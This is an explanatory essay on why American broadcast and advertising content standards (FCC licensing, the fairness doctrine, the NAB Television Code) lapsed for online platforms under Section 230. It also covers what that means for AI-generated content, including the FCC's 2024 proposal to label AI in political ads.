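# Why broadcast and advertising standards did not carry over to online platforms, and what that means for AI-generated content

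## What makes a content standard enforceable

A content standard is a rule about what people may publish, broadcast or advertise. Legislatures and regulators set some standards, and industries set others for themselves. For most of the twentieth century, American radio and television stations, newspapers and advertisers worked under such rules. The rules varied widely in strictness, but a regulator or an injured reader could usually find someone to hold responsible for breaking them. When websites, search engines and social networks took over much of the same material, most of the standards did not carry over. The reasons matter again now that AI systems write advertisements, answer questions and make pictures of real people, because a rule for that material also needs someone who can be held responsible for breaking it.

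### One diet ad and three outlets

The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency) has a guide for media staff on fraudulent diet ads. It includes a made-up ad for FatFoe, a pill that supposedly removes any need to diet, in which a customer says, "I lost 36 pounds in 5 short weeks." The claim cannot be true, because according to experts the agency consulted, no supplement, cream or patch causes a loss of even two pounds a week for a month without dieting or exercise. Suppose that FatFoe's maker offers this ad to a television station, a newspaper and a social network.

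An advertiser is liable for a false ad whichever medium it uses. The U.S. Code's section on the *Dissemination of false advertisements* makes it unlawful to spread a false ad for food, drugs, devices, services or cosmetics "by any means", and a seller must have scientific proof before the ad runs. But sellers who run false ads are hard to catch. The FTC warns media companies that fly-by-night advertisers have often disappeared by the time their bills are due. The outlet is easier to find and will still be in business, so it matters a good deal whether it is also liable for the ad.

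American television stations were responsible, at least on paper, for the advertising they broadcast. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the stations, and its *Adoption of Standards Designed to Eliminate Deceptive Advertising from Television* (1971) repeated a 1960 policy that a licensee must take all reasonable measures to keep deceptive advertising off the air, a duty that "is personal to the licensee and may not be delegated." The station had to review the copy before broadcast and take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the advertiser was reliable and could deliver what the ad promised. If it failed to do so, the FCC could renew its license for a short term only, refuse to renew it, or revoke it.

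Newspapers are not licensed, and media outlets in general have no obligation to make sure that an advertiser's product claims are accurate, according to a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014). Federal law attaches criminal penalties to some false ads, but the U.S. Code exempts publishers, broadcasters and advertising agencies unless they refuse to give the FTC the name and address of whoever placed the ad. The exemption does not limit the FTC's civil powers, but the FCC observed in 1971 that FTC complaints seldom included the stations and papers that had carried an ad. A newspaper mostly risks its reputation, and the FTC's guide appeals to that concern when it asks outlets to give seven impossible claims a second look.

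When the ad runs on the social network, it falls under Section 230, the 1996 US law that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else provides. Because the diet company wrote the ad, a customer who sues the network for carrying it will usually fail. The law has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law (Brannon and Holmes 2024, *Section 230*). The network may also have its own rule. Pinterest announced a ban on all weight-loss ads, but the watchdog group Truth in Advertising later found such ads on the site (*TINA's Take*). Under this kind of self-regulation, the company that writes the rule also decides how strictly to enforce it.

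### Three older regimes

The three outlets come from different legal traditions, and broadcasting's was the strictest. From 1927, a federal regulator assigned radio frequencies, and later television channels, to applicants who would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Supreme Court upheld content requirements because frequencies were scarce. Licenses lasted for a limited term, and a station had to justify renewal.

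Print was regulated more loosely than broadcasting. Nobody needs the government's permission to start a newspaper, and courts have closely protected that freedom. In 1969 the Supreme Court upheld an FCC rule that gave people a chance to reply on air when a station attacked them. Five years later it struck down a state law that gave political candidates the same right of reply in newspapers, although the paper in question had a near monopoly in Miami. Mitra (2001) compares the two decisions in *The Death of Media Regulation in the Age of the Internet*. People could still sue newspapers for defamation, and newspaper advertisers had to obey the same law as other advertisers.

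Advertising law applied to sellers in both broadcast and print, and affected the media themselves only indirectly. Where it did put some pressure on the media, that pressure came from the broadcast license. Under a 1961 arrangement, the FCC sent stations the FTC's notices about deceptive ads. A station that knowingly ran an ad after the FTC had issued a final order against that ad raised questions about whether the station was operating in the public interest. Newspapers had no equivalent regulator.

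### Publisher, distributor, immunity

Besides the regulator there is the private lawsuit, and here the law has long separated those who publish from those who merely pass things on. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, explains the difference through defamation, meaning false statements that damage a reputation. Imagine that the FatFoe ad also accuses a named doctor of poisoning patients with a rival pill. The newspaper that prints the accusation has publisher liability: the law treats it as if it had made the statement itself, and under the traditional rule it was liable even if it did not know the statement was false. (Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has required proof of some fault in many defamation cases, but the paper still answers for the words as its own.)

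A bookseller who stocks a magazine with the same ad has distributor liability, which means he is liable only if he knows, or has reason to know, what the magazine contains. He doesn't have to read his whole stock in advance, but he risks liability if he keeps selling the magazine after the doctor has written to him with the facts. Libraries and telegraph operators were in the same position.

The law goes easier on booksellers to protect their readers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), an obscenity case, the Supreme Court refused to let a state punish a bookseller who did not know what was in a book, because fear of punishment would lead booksellers to remove books from their shelves and leave the public with less to read. *Statement of Daphne Keller* (Keller, 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, argues that the milder, notice-based rule has a similar fault online, since the cheapest response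 to any complaint is to remove the material. Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, cites Google's figures on requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop results about them. The requests covered 7.8 million web pages, and by Google's own count nearly half were legally invalid. The figure also shows that a large company can and does reject bad requests, though a small one may not have the staff.

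Since 1997, courts have read Section 230 to rule out both publisher and distributor liability, so an online service may leave a false post up even after the victim has complained about it repeatedly. This immunity covers only other people's material. A service that creates or develops content, even in part, is an "information content provider" under the statute and can be held liable for that content like anyone else.

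Conditional immunity is a middle form that lasts only while the protected party meets certain duties. Advertising law has given newspapers and stations such an exemption since 1938, and they lose it if they refuse to name the advertiser.

Even the description of Section 230 as an "immunity" has become less secure. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company whose Section 230 defense fails at the start of a case cannot immediately appeal that decision. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) objects for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that services large and small will now have to fight long, expensive lawsuits before they can get out of them. Techdirt criticizes the ruling more bluntly in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove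 The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Both are committed defenders of the law, but the concern about cost has some basis. Keller gives the example of Veoh, a video site much like YouTube, which won its copyright cases but went bankrupt in the process.

### Five conditions

A content standard is enforceable to the extent that five conditions hold. Television stations met these conditions, but social networks do not. Each of the cases, from the broadcast license to the lawsuits over chatbots, can be assessed against them.

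1. There is an identifiable party who answers for the content. The FCC secured this by making the duty personal to the licensee, so that a station could not blame the network or the advertising agency.
2. That party has something to lose, whether a license, a sum in damages or the trust of its readers.
3. Somebody checks the material before it goes out. Broadcasters call this clearance, and in a letter to media companies in 2014 the FTC described in-house clearance as the "most effective front-line defense" against fraudulent diet ads.
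4. The gatekeepers are few. A regulator can keep an eye on a handful of networks and a few hundred stations in a way that it cannot with millions of people who post for themselves.
5. The rule is definite, and it is lawful to apply. "No skin patch causes substantial weight loss" is a rule that a sales clerk can use, whereas the FCC doubted in 1971 that it could write "courtesy and good taste" into a regulation.

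A television station around 1971 would have met all five conditions for the FatFoe ad. The newspaper comes fairly close. It has a known owner, someone looks over the ads, and most cities have few papers, but it faces little legal risk. The social network is also identifiable, and it can use the FTC's list of impossible claims as easily as anyone. It falls short on the second condition because Section 230 removes most of the legal risk, and on the third to the extent that it runs ads without properly reviewing them.

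The fourth condition is harder to judge. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired a March 2026 hearing on thirty years of Section 230, recalled a time when "a handful of TV networks and giant newspaper publishers" decided what people heard. He also complained that Big Tech had become the new gatekeeper. He has a point on both counts. A few companies are gatekeepers again, but each carries far more speakers than any network did.

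A standard can be enforceable and still go unenforced. The 1971 FCC document was a reply to law students who had petitioned for stricter rules, arguing that both the FTC and the industry's own policing had failed. The petition came when all five conditions were arguably in place, and the commissioners called it thoughtful, though they did not accept all of its argument.

### Rival explanations

People who have looked at the same history disagree about why the standards lapsed. Five explanations recur.

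- The legal basis was tied to scarce airwaves. Mitra, then a law student at New York University, argued in 2001 that the reasons the Supreme Court had given for upholding broadcast and cable rules largely do not apply to the internet, where anyone can publish without crowding out anyone else.
- Section 230 removed liability. This is the premise of the bill announced in Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), which would repeal the law after two years, and a co-sponsor, Senator Peter Welch, calls the law a shield for the biggest companies in a statement from the Office of Senator Lindsey Graham (2025).
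- There are too many speakers to check. A federal court took this view as early as 1991, in a case that Rozenshtein recounts, when it held that the online service CompuServe could no more examine every publication it carried than a library or newsstand could.
- The older rules were already on their way out before the internet arrived. This explanation rests on dates more than on any one advocate: the FCC gave up the fairness doctrine, its requirement of balanced coverage, in 1987, as Mitra notes, and the television industry had dropped its own code in 1983.
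- Nothing failed, because the result is freer speech. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, hold that the broadcasting rules gave officials leverage over political speech that the Constitution would never have allowed them over print, and Tuccille (2026), in *Section 230's Legal Protections for Internet Speech Face New Challenge*, credits Section 230 with making comment sections and social media possible at all.

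These explanations can be partly true together, but they lead to different expectations. If the standards rested entirely on scarce airwaves, the ban on false advertising, which never depended on scarcity, should have carried over to the internet largely intact. If Section 230 was the cause, Britain and the European Union, which never adopted so broad a protection, should have kept more of their standards. If the problem is scale, paid ads should be easier to police than ordinary posts, because a platform can ask who each advertiser is when it takes payment. If the rules were already lapsing, television should show the same decline before most households were online. Those who think nothing failed need examples of worthwhile speech that the older system would have kept from the public. In a current example from Keller, CBS, whose stations need FCC licenses, declined to air Stephen Colbert's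 interview with the Senate candidate James Talarico, but viewers could still watch it on YouTube.

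## The broadcast license: how the FCC policed radio and television

The television station in the diet-ad example had reason to check its advertising because the government could take back its license. Licensing began as a way to prevent interference. When two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, listeners hear neither properly, but under a 1912 law the Secretary of Commerce could not turn an applicant away. *It's Time to End the Zombie Reign of Red Lion Broadcasting* (Cameron, 2024) cites estimates that Americans owned fewer than 50,000 radio receivers at the end of 1920 and at least 600,000 thirteen months later, while government, commercial and amateur stations transmitted over one another. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which set up a Federal Radio Commission to decide who could broadcast, and in 1934 it gave the job to the FCC.

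### The terms of the license

The FCC gives a station exclusive use of a frequency in one area, free of charge and ordinarily for eight years. In return, the station must operate in the public interest. According to the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by ABC, a station's obligations include keeping files open for public inspection, offering rival political candidates equal opportunities for airtime, and not airing hoaxes, indecent material or distorted news.

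Toward the end of its license term, a station applies for renewal. The FCC must renew the license if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations of the law or the FCC's rules, and has not built up a pattern of smaller ones. Anyone with a recognized stake can file a petition to deny, and anyone can send an informal objection. If the filings raise a substantial question of fact, the FCC must hold a hearing, and the station stays on the air until the hearing and any appeals are over. These rules date from 1996 and favor the station. Before then, a competitor could apply for the same frequency when a license came up for renewal, and the FCC would compare the two applicants.

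Between renewals, the FCC mostly relies on complaints rather than monitoring broadcasts for violations. When someone complains, the staff may ask the station for a recording or an explanation. The commission can then drop the matter, issue a warning, propose a fine, or renew the license for a shorter term next time. As a last resort, it can revoke the license.

Congress also forbade the FCC, in the same statute, to censor broadcasts or to "interfere with the right of free speech." Because the agency judged stations partly by their programs, it was bound to come into conflict with this ban, and it did almost immediately.

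### Stations that lost their licenses

John Brinkley, who owned KFKB in Milford, Kansas, was famous for implanting goat glands in men as a cure for impotence. On a program called *Medical Question Box*, he read letters from listeners he had never examined and prescribed his own numbered remedies, which druggists sold, paying him a share. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew his license. Brinkley called this censorship, but in 1931 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that the commission had not inspected his programs before they aired and had only considered his past conduct. Brinkley then began broadcasting from a very powerful station just across the Mexican border, where the commission had no authority, and Americans kept listening to him for years.

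Robert Shuler, a Methodist preacher in Los Angeles, used his church's station, KGEF, to attack judges, city officials, Catholics and Jews. He once announced that he had damaging information about a man he did not name, and would broadcast it unless the man gave a hundred dollars. Several people paid. The commission refused to renew the station's license, and the same court upheld the refusal in 1932. The judges reasoned that Shuler could say what he liked elsewhere but had no right to a federal permit to say it by radio. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped Minnesota from shutting down a newspaper that printed comparable abuse.

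The threat of losing its license could be enough to change what a station broadcast. According to Cameron, the FCC renewed the Yankee Network's Boston license in 1940 only after the station promised to stop broadcasting editorials. The commission wrote that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate," and it kept that position for most of the decade.

In the best-known case, a court stopped the FCC from renewing a station's license. WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, served an area where close to half the people were Black, and civil rights groups accused it of keeping supporters of integration off the air and cutting away from network programs about race. The United Church of Christ petitioned against renewal. The FCC replied that viewers had no standing to object, and renewed the license for one year. In 1966 the appeals court held that viewers did have standing, because the commission could not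 notice everything itself and the public had the most direct interest in what a station broadcast. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that a license came "burdened by enforceable public obligations." The FCC then held a hearing, put most of the burden of proof on the objectors and renewed the license again. The court threw out that renewal in 1969, and a new operator took over the station in 1971. The case took seven years, and it is the reason ordinary viewers can file petitions to deny today.

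### Red Lion and Pacifica

The fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in a 1949 report, required stations to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views. In November 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk in which the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book against Barry Goldwater. Hargis said a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC sided with Cook.

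The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FCC in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The Court reasoned that if a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, ninety must stay silent whatever the government does, and the other ten have no constitutional right to be chosen. The government could therefore require a licensee to act as "a proxy or fiduciary" for the rest of the community, and the rights of viewers and listeners came before the broadcaster's. The station's owners had warned that such duties would scare broadcasters away from controversy, but the Court found no evidence of this and said the FCC could reconsider if any appeared.

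*FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) rested on other grounds. At about two in the afternoon, a New York radio station had played George Carlin's comic monologue on words nobody could say on the air, and a man complained that he had heard it while driving with his young son. The FCC did not fine the station, but it kept the complaint on file to use when the station's license came up for renewal. The Court allowed this by five votes to four. It reasoned that broadcasts reached people uninvited in their homes, that a warning at the start could not protect those who tuned in halfway, and that children too young to read could hear them. The justices also held, much as the judges in Brinkley's case had, that the FCC may not edit a program in advance but may consider it after it has aired. The ruling covered words that adults could lawfully hear in a club or buy on a record. The FCC later allowed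 stations to broadcast indecent material between ten at night and six in the morning.

### How much the FCC used its powers

By broadcasting historians' counts, the FCC revoked or refused to renew roughly 140 licenses between 1934 and the late 1970s, in an industry that had grown to more than 8,000 stations. The most common reason was lying to the commission, and others included concealed ownership and cheating advertisers over billing. Programming was the main ground in only a handful of cases, few of them clear-cut. WXUR, a fundamentalist station near Philadelphia, is usually named as the only station to lose its license under the fairness doctrine. But when the appeals court upheld the decision in 1972, one of the two judges in the majority did so only because the station had misled the FCC about the programs it planned.

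Fines for indecency were also rare for a long time. The FCC penalized nobody for indecent speech for nearly a decade after *Pacifica*. It then began pursuing Howard Stern's radio show, whose owner paid $1.7 million to settle in 1995. Enforcement peaked in 2004, after Janet Jackson's breast was briefly visible during the Super Bowl halftime show. The FCC received more than a million indecency complaints that year, many of them from organized campaigns, and imposed penalties and reached settlements totaling nearly $8 million. It fined CBS's stations $550,000 for the Super Bowl, about a quarter of the price of a thirty-second advertisement during the game, but an appeals court threw the fine out.

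Congress raised the maximum indecency fine tenfold in 2006, to $325,000 per violation, and in 2015 the FCC proposed that full amount against a Virginia station for a few seconds of explicit video in a news report. In 2012, however, the Supreme Court had set aside the FCC's findings against Fox and ABC because the commission had changed its policy on isolated swearing and brief nudity without giving fair notice. The FCC could hold a station responsible for indecency and fine it heavily, but after eighty years stations still could not tell exactly what the standard prohibited.

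With figures this small, most of the effect must have come from the threat. A network could absorb a fine, but losing the license ended the business, and a station's lawyers did not need to think that likely to advise caution. *The Overly Active Corpse of Red Lion* (Hazlett, Oh and Clark, 2010) goes further, calling the public-interest requirements little enforced and markedly unsuccessful, and says that supporters of such regulation agree. It also complains that the fairness doctrine suppressed a good deal of speech. These claims are compatible if, as seems likely, a rule can fail to produce good programs and still frighten people out of making risky ones.

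### How the fairness doctrine ended

The FCC itself abandoned the fairness doctrine over about three years, as *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector* (Trouillard, 2024) describes. In 1984 the Supreme Court noted the growing criticism of the scarcity argument and said it would not reconsider without some signal from Congress or the FCC. Mark Fowler, the FCC chairman appointed by President Reagan, was willing to give that signal. The commission's 1985 report concluded that the doctrine let officials intimidate broadcasters and discouraged stations from covering controversy, since a station that stayed silent seldom had to offer anyone a reply. It was unclear whether Congress had written the doctrine into law in 1959, in which case the FCC could not drop it, but an appeals court decided in 1986 that it had not. In June 1987 Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made the doctrine law,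 and two months later the FCC voted 4–0 to end it.

ABC's lawyers now cite the FCC's 1987 vote to repeal the fairness doctrine as a finding that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and the FCC did say so. Trouillard treats the repeal as a policy choice, because the court that upheld it in 1989 relied only on the policy grounds and left the constitutional question open. Her legal argument is stronger, since no court ever overruled *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court decision that upheld the doctrine. Hazlett and colleagues cite a statistical study of radio after 1987 as evidence that the doctrine had held discussion back. Talk radio did grow quickly after the repeal, but AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM in those years and needed something else to broadcast.

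Whatever one makes of the repeal, it came four years before the first website. The internet cannot have caused it.

### Cable television as a test

Cable channels reach viewers by wire or satellite and need no broadcast license, so the indecency rule does not cover them. When Congress tried to confine sexually explicit cable channels to late-night hours, the Supreme Court struck down the law in *United States v. Playboy* (2000), reasoning that a household could ask its cable company to block the channel. But a cable channel is the publisher of its programs and has no protection like Section 230. If standards had depended on the license, cable would have dropped them all.

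Cable television dropped some broadcast standards. HBO, which is funded by subscriptions, carried nudity and swearing from early on. Channels that sell advertising were much slower to follow, and many kept in-house standards departments that cut words and scenes the FCC had no power to forbid. They had to satisfy both advertisers and the cable companies that chose which channels to carry.

Defamation suits, rather than licensing, upheld standards of accuracy about named people. Fox News has no FCC license to lose, yet in 2023 it paid $787.5 million to settle a suit by Dominion Voting Systems over false claims about the 2020 election. No FCC fine has come close to that amount. The lawsuit did not stop the claims from airing, but Dominion obtained the settlement without a regulator's help.

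Congress made one exception for cable. A cable company must set aside some channels for the public and for outside programmers, and since it may not edit most of what they show, the law protects it from libel and false-advertising suits over those channels. Similarly, a broadcast station may not censor a candidate's own political ad, so in 1959 the Supreme Court held that nobody could sue the station for libel over one. In both cases the outlet is protected because it has no control over the material, whereas Section 230 also protects services that have control and use it.

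### Was scarcity ever the reason?

The Supreme Court first made the scarcity argument in 1943, when NBC challenged limits on the networks' control over their affiliated stations. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that radio differed from other media because not everyone could use it. The FCC therefore had to choose between applicants, and if two were equally competent and solvent, it could hardly choose without looking at their programs.

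The economist Ronald Coase answered him in 1959. Land, labor and capital are scarce too, and people usually get them by bidding. On this view, the chaos of the 1920s came from a lack of property rights in frequencies. A field would be chaotic too if anyone could plant wheat on it and anyone else could park cars on it, but that would not be a reason for the government to choose the crop. The FCC began auctioning licenses in 1994, mostly for mobile phones, and the auctions worked. A commentary for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, adds that interference does not depend on what a station says, so a Republican program blurs a neighboring signal as much as a Democratic one. Hazlett and colleagues point out that the Court declined to extend the scarcity argument to cable or the internet, although both can reach people through the air.

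Trouillard accepts most of this criticism but still thinks the duties were legitimate. She argues that the government created the broadcasting market by giving a few companies exclusive rights, and that whoever grants a privilege can attach conditions to protect the people it leaves out. This is why the Court in *Red Lion* called licensees fiduciaries. She argues that Section 230 is also a legal privilege, so Congress could make platforms' protection under it depend on public-service duties without violating the First Amendment.

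Her reading explains why courts went on upholding the rules when there were more stations than newspapers, which scarcity alone cannot. But *Red Lion* does not separate the two ideas as clearly as her argument requires, since the Court combined them in the phrase "the privilege of using scarce radio frequencies." The Federalist Society commentary also objects that governments have granted a great deal of land without becoming entitled to regulate what landowners say. The argument is weaker still for platforms, because a license to broadcast on channel 7 keeps everyone else in the city off that channel, while Section 230 covers a hobbyist's message board on the same terms as Facebook and excludes nobody. If Congress wants to attach duties to Section 230, it will need a different justification from the one that worked for television.

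### The license as a political weapon

In 1973 Justice William Douglas warned that the fairness doctrine would let "administration after administration" toy with radio and television for its own ends. The events of 2025 and 2026 support his warning, although the doctrine had ended long before.

Days before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, FCC staff dismissed a complaint that ABC had favored Kamala Harris in a presidential debate, writing that the agency should not be a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism." Brendan Carr, the new chairman, soon revived the complaint, and in March he opened an investigation into diversity policies at Disney, which owns ABC. On April 27, 2026, Trump called for ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for license renewal, although the first of their licenses did not expire until 2028.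 According to ABC's brief, *ABC v. FCC Memorandum* (2026), the FCC had not ordered any station to renew early for more than fifty years until the day before the ABC order.

The FCC relied on a rule that lets it call for an early application when an investigation requires one, and it told the court that Disney had answered its questions about discrimination poorly. Carr also made a broader argument, telling Fox Business that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people" in which they received free airwaves worth billions in exchange for serving the public interest (Noveck (2026), *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). This closely follows the reasoning of *Red Lion*. Six groups or individuals filed petitions to deny, among them the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against media bias (Jacobson (2026), *Bozell Seeks FCC Refusal To Renew ABC Station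 Licenses*). The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, called the early review unprecedented.

ABC sued in August, and on November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review, writing that it was "not a close case." NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses. The FCC had argued that the stations suffered no harm because they could keep broadcasting. The judge replied that the risk alone was enough to deter "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness." As examples, ABC's lawyers had told her that *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the 2026 elections, and that ABC put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico on YouTube instead of on television, as CBS had done with Stephen Colbert's.

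Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the commission, called the FCC "a paper tiger" after the ruling. That describes its record in court, but the commission had already changed what ABC put on the air. The injunction is also narrower than ABC wanted. AliKhan refused to forbid other kinds of pressure, formal or informal, because ABC had not said what they might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). Carr says the FCC will appeal (Butts 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

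This episode raises a problem for proposals to license online platforms. A license gives a regulator so much leverage that it rarely has to act, which gives courts few chances to check how the regulator uses that leverage. ABC could afford to sue, but a small station might well have given in after the first letter.

### Who paid for this, and did a machine make it?

The sponsorship disclosure rule has attracted much less of this suspicion. Since 1927 stations have had to tell audiences when someone has paid for what they are hearing, and who paid. Congress tightened the rule in 1960, after disc jockeys had taken secret payments to play records, and stations must now use reasonable diligence to find out who the sponsor is. The FCC has to judge only whether the station named the payer, not whether the message is true or decent. Penalties can be large. In 2017 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair,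 a large station owner, $13.4 million for airing segments paid for by a cancer institute's backers as though they were news. That was more than the total of the FCC's indecency penalties in 2004.

In July 2024 the FCC proposed to extend this approach to artificial intelligence. Stations would have had to ask anyone buying a political ad whether it contained AI-generated content and, if it did, say so on air and in their public files on political advertising. The proposal would not have banned any ad or required anyone to check whether the pictures were misleading. It covered radio and television stations and cable and satellite services, because those are the companies the FCC has such authority over. It could not cover the same ad on YouTube, Facebook or a streaming service.

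The vote was 3–2, and Carr, then in the minority, made this gap one of his main objections. He argued that voters would hear a warning on their local station but none online, and might assume the unlabeled version was free of AI. He also thought that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule and should not try to do so this close to an election. The objection about the gap is fair, but it applies equally to the sponsorship rule, which has never covered online ads. By then, Google and Meta had written their own disclosure rules for political ads, and each company decides how to enforce its own.

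The FCC did not adopt its rule before the November 2024 election. Carr became chairman the following January, and the proposal has stalled. A station that runs an AI-generated campaign ad still has to announce who paid for it.

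## The television industry's own code, 1952 to 1983

Congress had forbidden the FCC to censor programs, so broadcasters themselves wrote most of the detailed rules about what Americans could see on television. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) put its Television Code into effect on March 1, 1952. The Code had reached its twenty-second edition by 1981 but was no longer in effect by 1983.

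### What stations promised

The first edition of *The Television Code* (1952), published by the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, as the NAB was then called, compared television to a guest in the viewer's home. Police officers had to appear dignified, camera angles could not dwell on performers' bodies, and a review board kept a list of banned words. One rule read, "Divorce is not treated casually nor justified as a solution for marital problems." Stations were to refuse ads for hard liquor, fortune-tellers and betting tips, and ads from any advertiser whose honesty they had good reason to doubt.

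The nineteenth edition of the National Association of Broadcasters' *The Television Code* (1976) no longer had the rule on divorce, and its advertising rules were more technical. Doctors, and actors playing doctors, could not sell medicines. Beer commercials could not show anyone drinking. The host of a children's show could not advertise anything during or next to the show. Testimonials had to be genuine, and advertisers had to produce evidence for their claims if the Code's staff asked. The staff also issued guidelines on weight-loss products. The NAB called its news standards merely "exhortatory" because of the First Amendment.

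The Code also limited advertising time. In 1976 it allowed network affiliates up to nine and a half minutes of commercials and other non-program material in a prime-time hour, and up to sixteen minutes in any other hour.

### A seal and what stood behind it

The Code Authority enforced the Code on about $770,000 a year. It checked program logs from a random selection of stations for one or two five-day periods annually. The NAB's television board could suspend a station for a "continuing, willful or gross violation" by a two-thirds vote, after notice and a hearing. A suspended station lost the right to display the NAB's Seal of Good Practice, but it paid no fine and could go on broadcasting. In 1959 a number of stations gave up the seal rather than drop commercials for Preparation H, a hemorrhoid ointment that the Code's reviewers considered too personal for television.

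Even so, over 65 percent of commercial stations subscribed to the Code in 1978, and they accounted for about 85 percent of viewing, according to *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982). Federal judge Harold Greene's opinion in this antitrust case against the Code is the fullest account of how it worked. Among network affiliates in the fifty largest markets, over 93 percent subscribed. The NAB conceded that many stations outside the Code also followed it.

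Fear of regulation explains this better than the seal does, since few viewers can have picked a channel by its seal. In 1963 the FCC considered making the Code's limits on commercials binding on every station. It dropped the idea the next year, partly because it thought the Code was working, and in 1974 it decided against rules on children's advertising for the same reason. In its own manual, the NAB called self-regulation "insurance" and "a basic defense of licensees profit and loss sheets." At license renewal, the FCC also sometimes noted in a station's favor that it had kept to the Code's time limits, although the FCC did not punish violations.

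Advertisers gave stations another reason to subscribe to the code. In a 1965 NAB survey, a substantial number of advertisers wanted to know whether a station subscribed, and some preferred stations that did. Advertisers who wanted to reach a national audience had to comply too, because the networks subscribed and expected commercials to follow the code. Stockton Helffrich, who ran the Code Authority, told the FCC that the mere power to drop a station "has its own inhibiting value."

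### The family hour

The Code's most troublesome rule began with the government. In 1974 congressional committees told the FCC to report on what it would do about sex and violence on television. FCC chairman Richard Wiley could not order the networks to clean up their schedules, so he met their executives and urged them to do it voluntarily. In April 1975 the NAB added a "family viewing" rule to the Code, which barred entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience from the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it (seven to nine o'clock in the East). CBS moved *All in the Family*, then the most popular show in the country, to a later slot.

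The writers', directors' and actors' guilds and the producer Norman Lear sued. In November 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles, Warren Ferguson, ruled that Wiley had gone beyond persuasion and made threats, and that the FCC, the networks and the NAB had all violated the First Amendment. He also called the Code a "joint attempt to monopolize the nation's airwaves." The NAB had required its members to subscribe to the Code since that April, and it dropped the requirement three months after the ruling.

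An appeals court set Ferguson's decision aside in 1979, holding that the complaint against the government should have gone to the FCC first. The FCC, judging its own conduct, cleared Wiley, its former chairman, in 1983. Ferguson had heard weeks of testimony, but no court ever finally decided whether Wiley had gone too far. In 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. Whether a chairman's urging amounts to coercion still depends on the facts.

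### United States v. NAB

The Justice Department attacked the Code from another direction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979) left the program standards alone and went after the limits on advertising, on the theory that stations and networks, which together sold more than $6 billion of airtime in 1977, had agreed to keep it scarce and therefore expensive. Three rules were at stake:

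- The time standards capped the minutes of commercials and other non-program material in each hour.
- The interruption standards capped the number of breaks in a program and the number of announcements in a row.
- The multiple-product standard barred an advertiser from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than sixty seconds.

American antitrust law condemns some agreements between competitors automatically, or "per se," because they almost always raise prices. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason," by examining their actual effect on competition. In March 1982 Greene applied the per se rule only to the multiple-product standard. Under that standard, a company that wanted to advertise two products in thirty seconds had to buy a full minute, which could cost over $100,000 more on a popular network show. This hurt small companies most, since they could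 not use a successful product to help sell a new one.

Greene relied on an appeals court ruling that macaroni manufacturers had acted illegally when they agreed on a standard recipe in order to use less durum wheat and push down its price. The broadcasters had instead forced up demand for the advertising time they sold. They argued that their rule reduced clutter, but Greene pointed out that it allowed six products in a one-minute commercial while forbidding two in a 30-second one.

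He sent the time and interruption standards to trial. Airtime and frequencies are limited, and the FCC already discouraged excessive advertising, so commercial time might have been just as scarce without the Code. The government had some evidence suggesting a financial motive, including a 1963 staff memo that described "obvious revenue opportunities for all" in one proposed change. NAB officials swore that revenue had never been a consideration.

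The NAB also argued that the Code was voluntary and served the public. Greene answered that people who fix prices nearly always do so voluntarily, and that a body with monitors, hearings and penalties was not merely giving advice. On the public interest, he followed a 1978 Supreme Court decision against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful, and that only Congress can make that exception.

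The parties settled in July without a trial, and Greene entered the *Final Judgment* (1982) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on November 23. The judgment barred the NAB for ten years from adopting or even suggesting any limit on the amount, length or placement of television advertising. Individual stations could still set their own limits, and the NAB could still ask Congress or the FCC to impose them.

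### Why the rest of the Code went too

The settlement did not affect the rules on liquor, violence, medical claims or children's hosts (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 1982), but the NAB still abolished the whole Code in January 1983.

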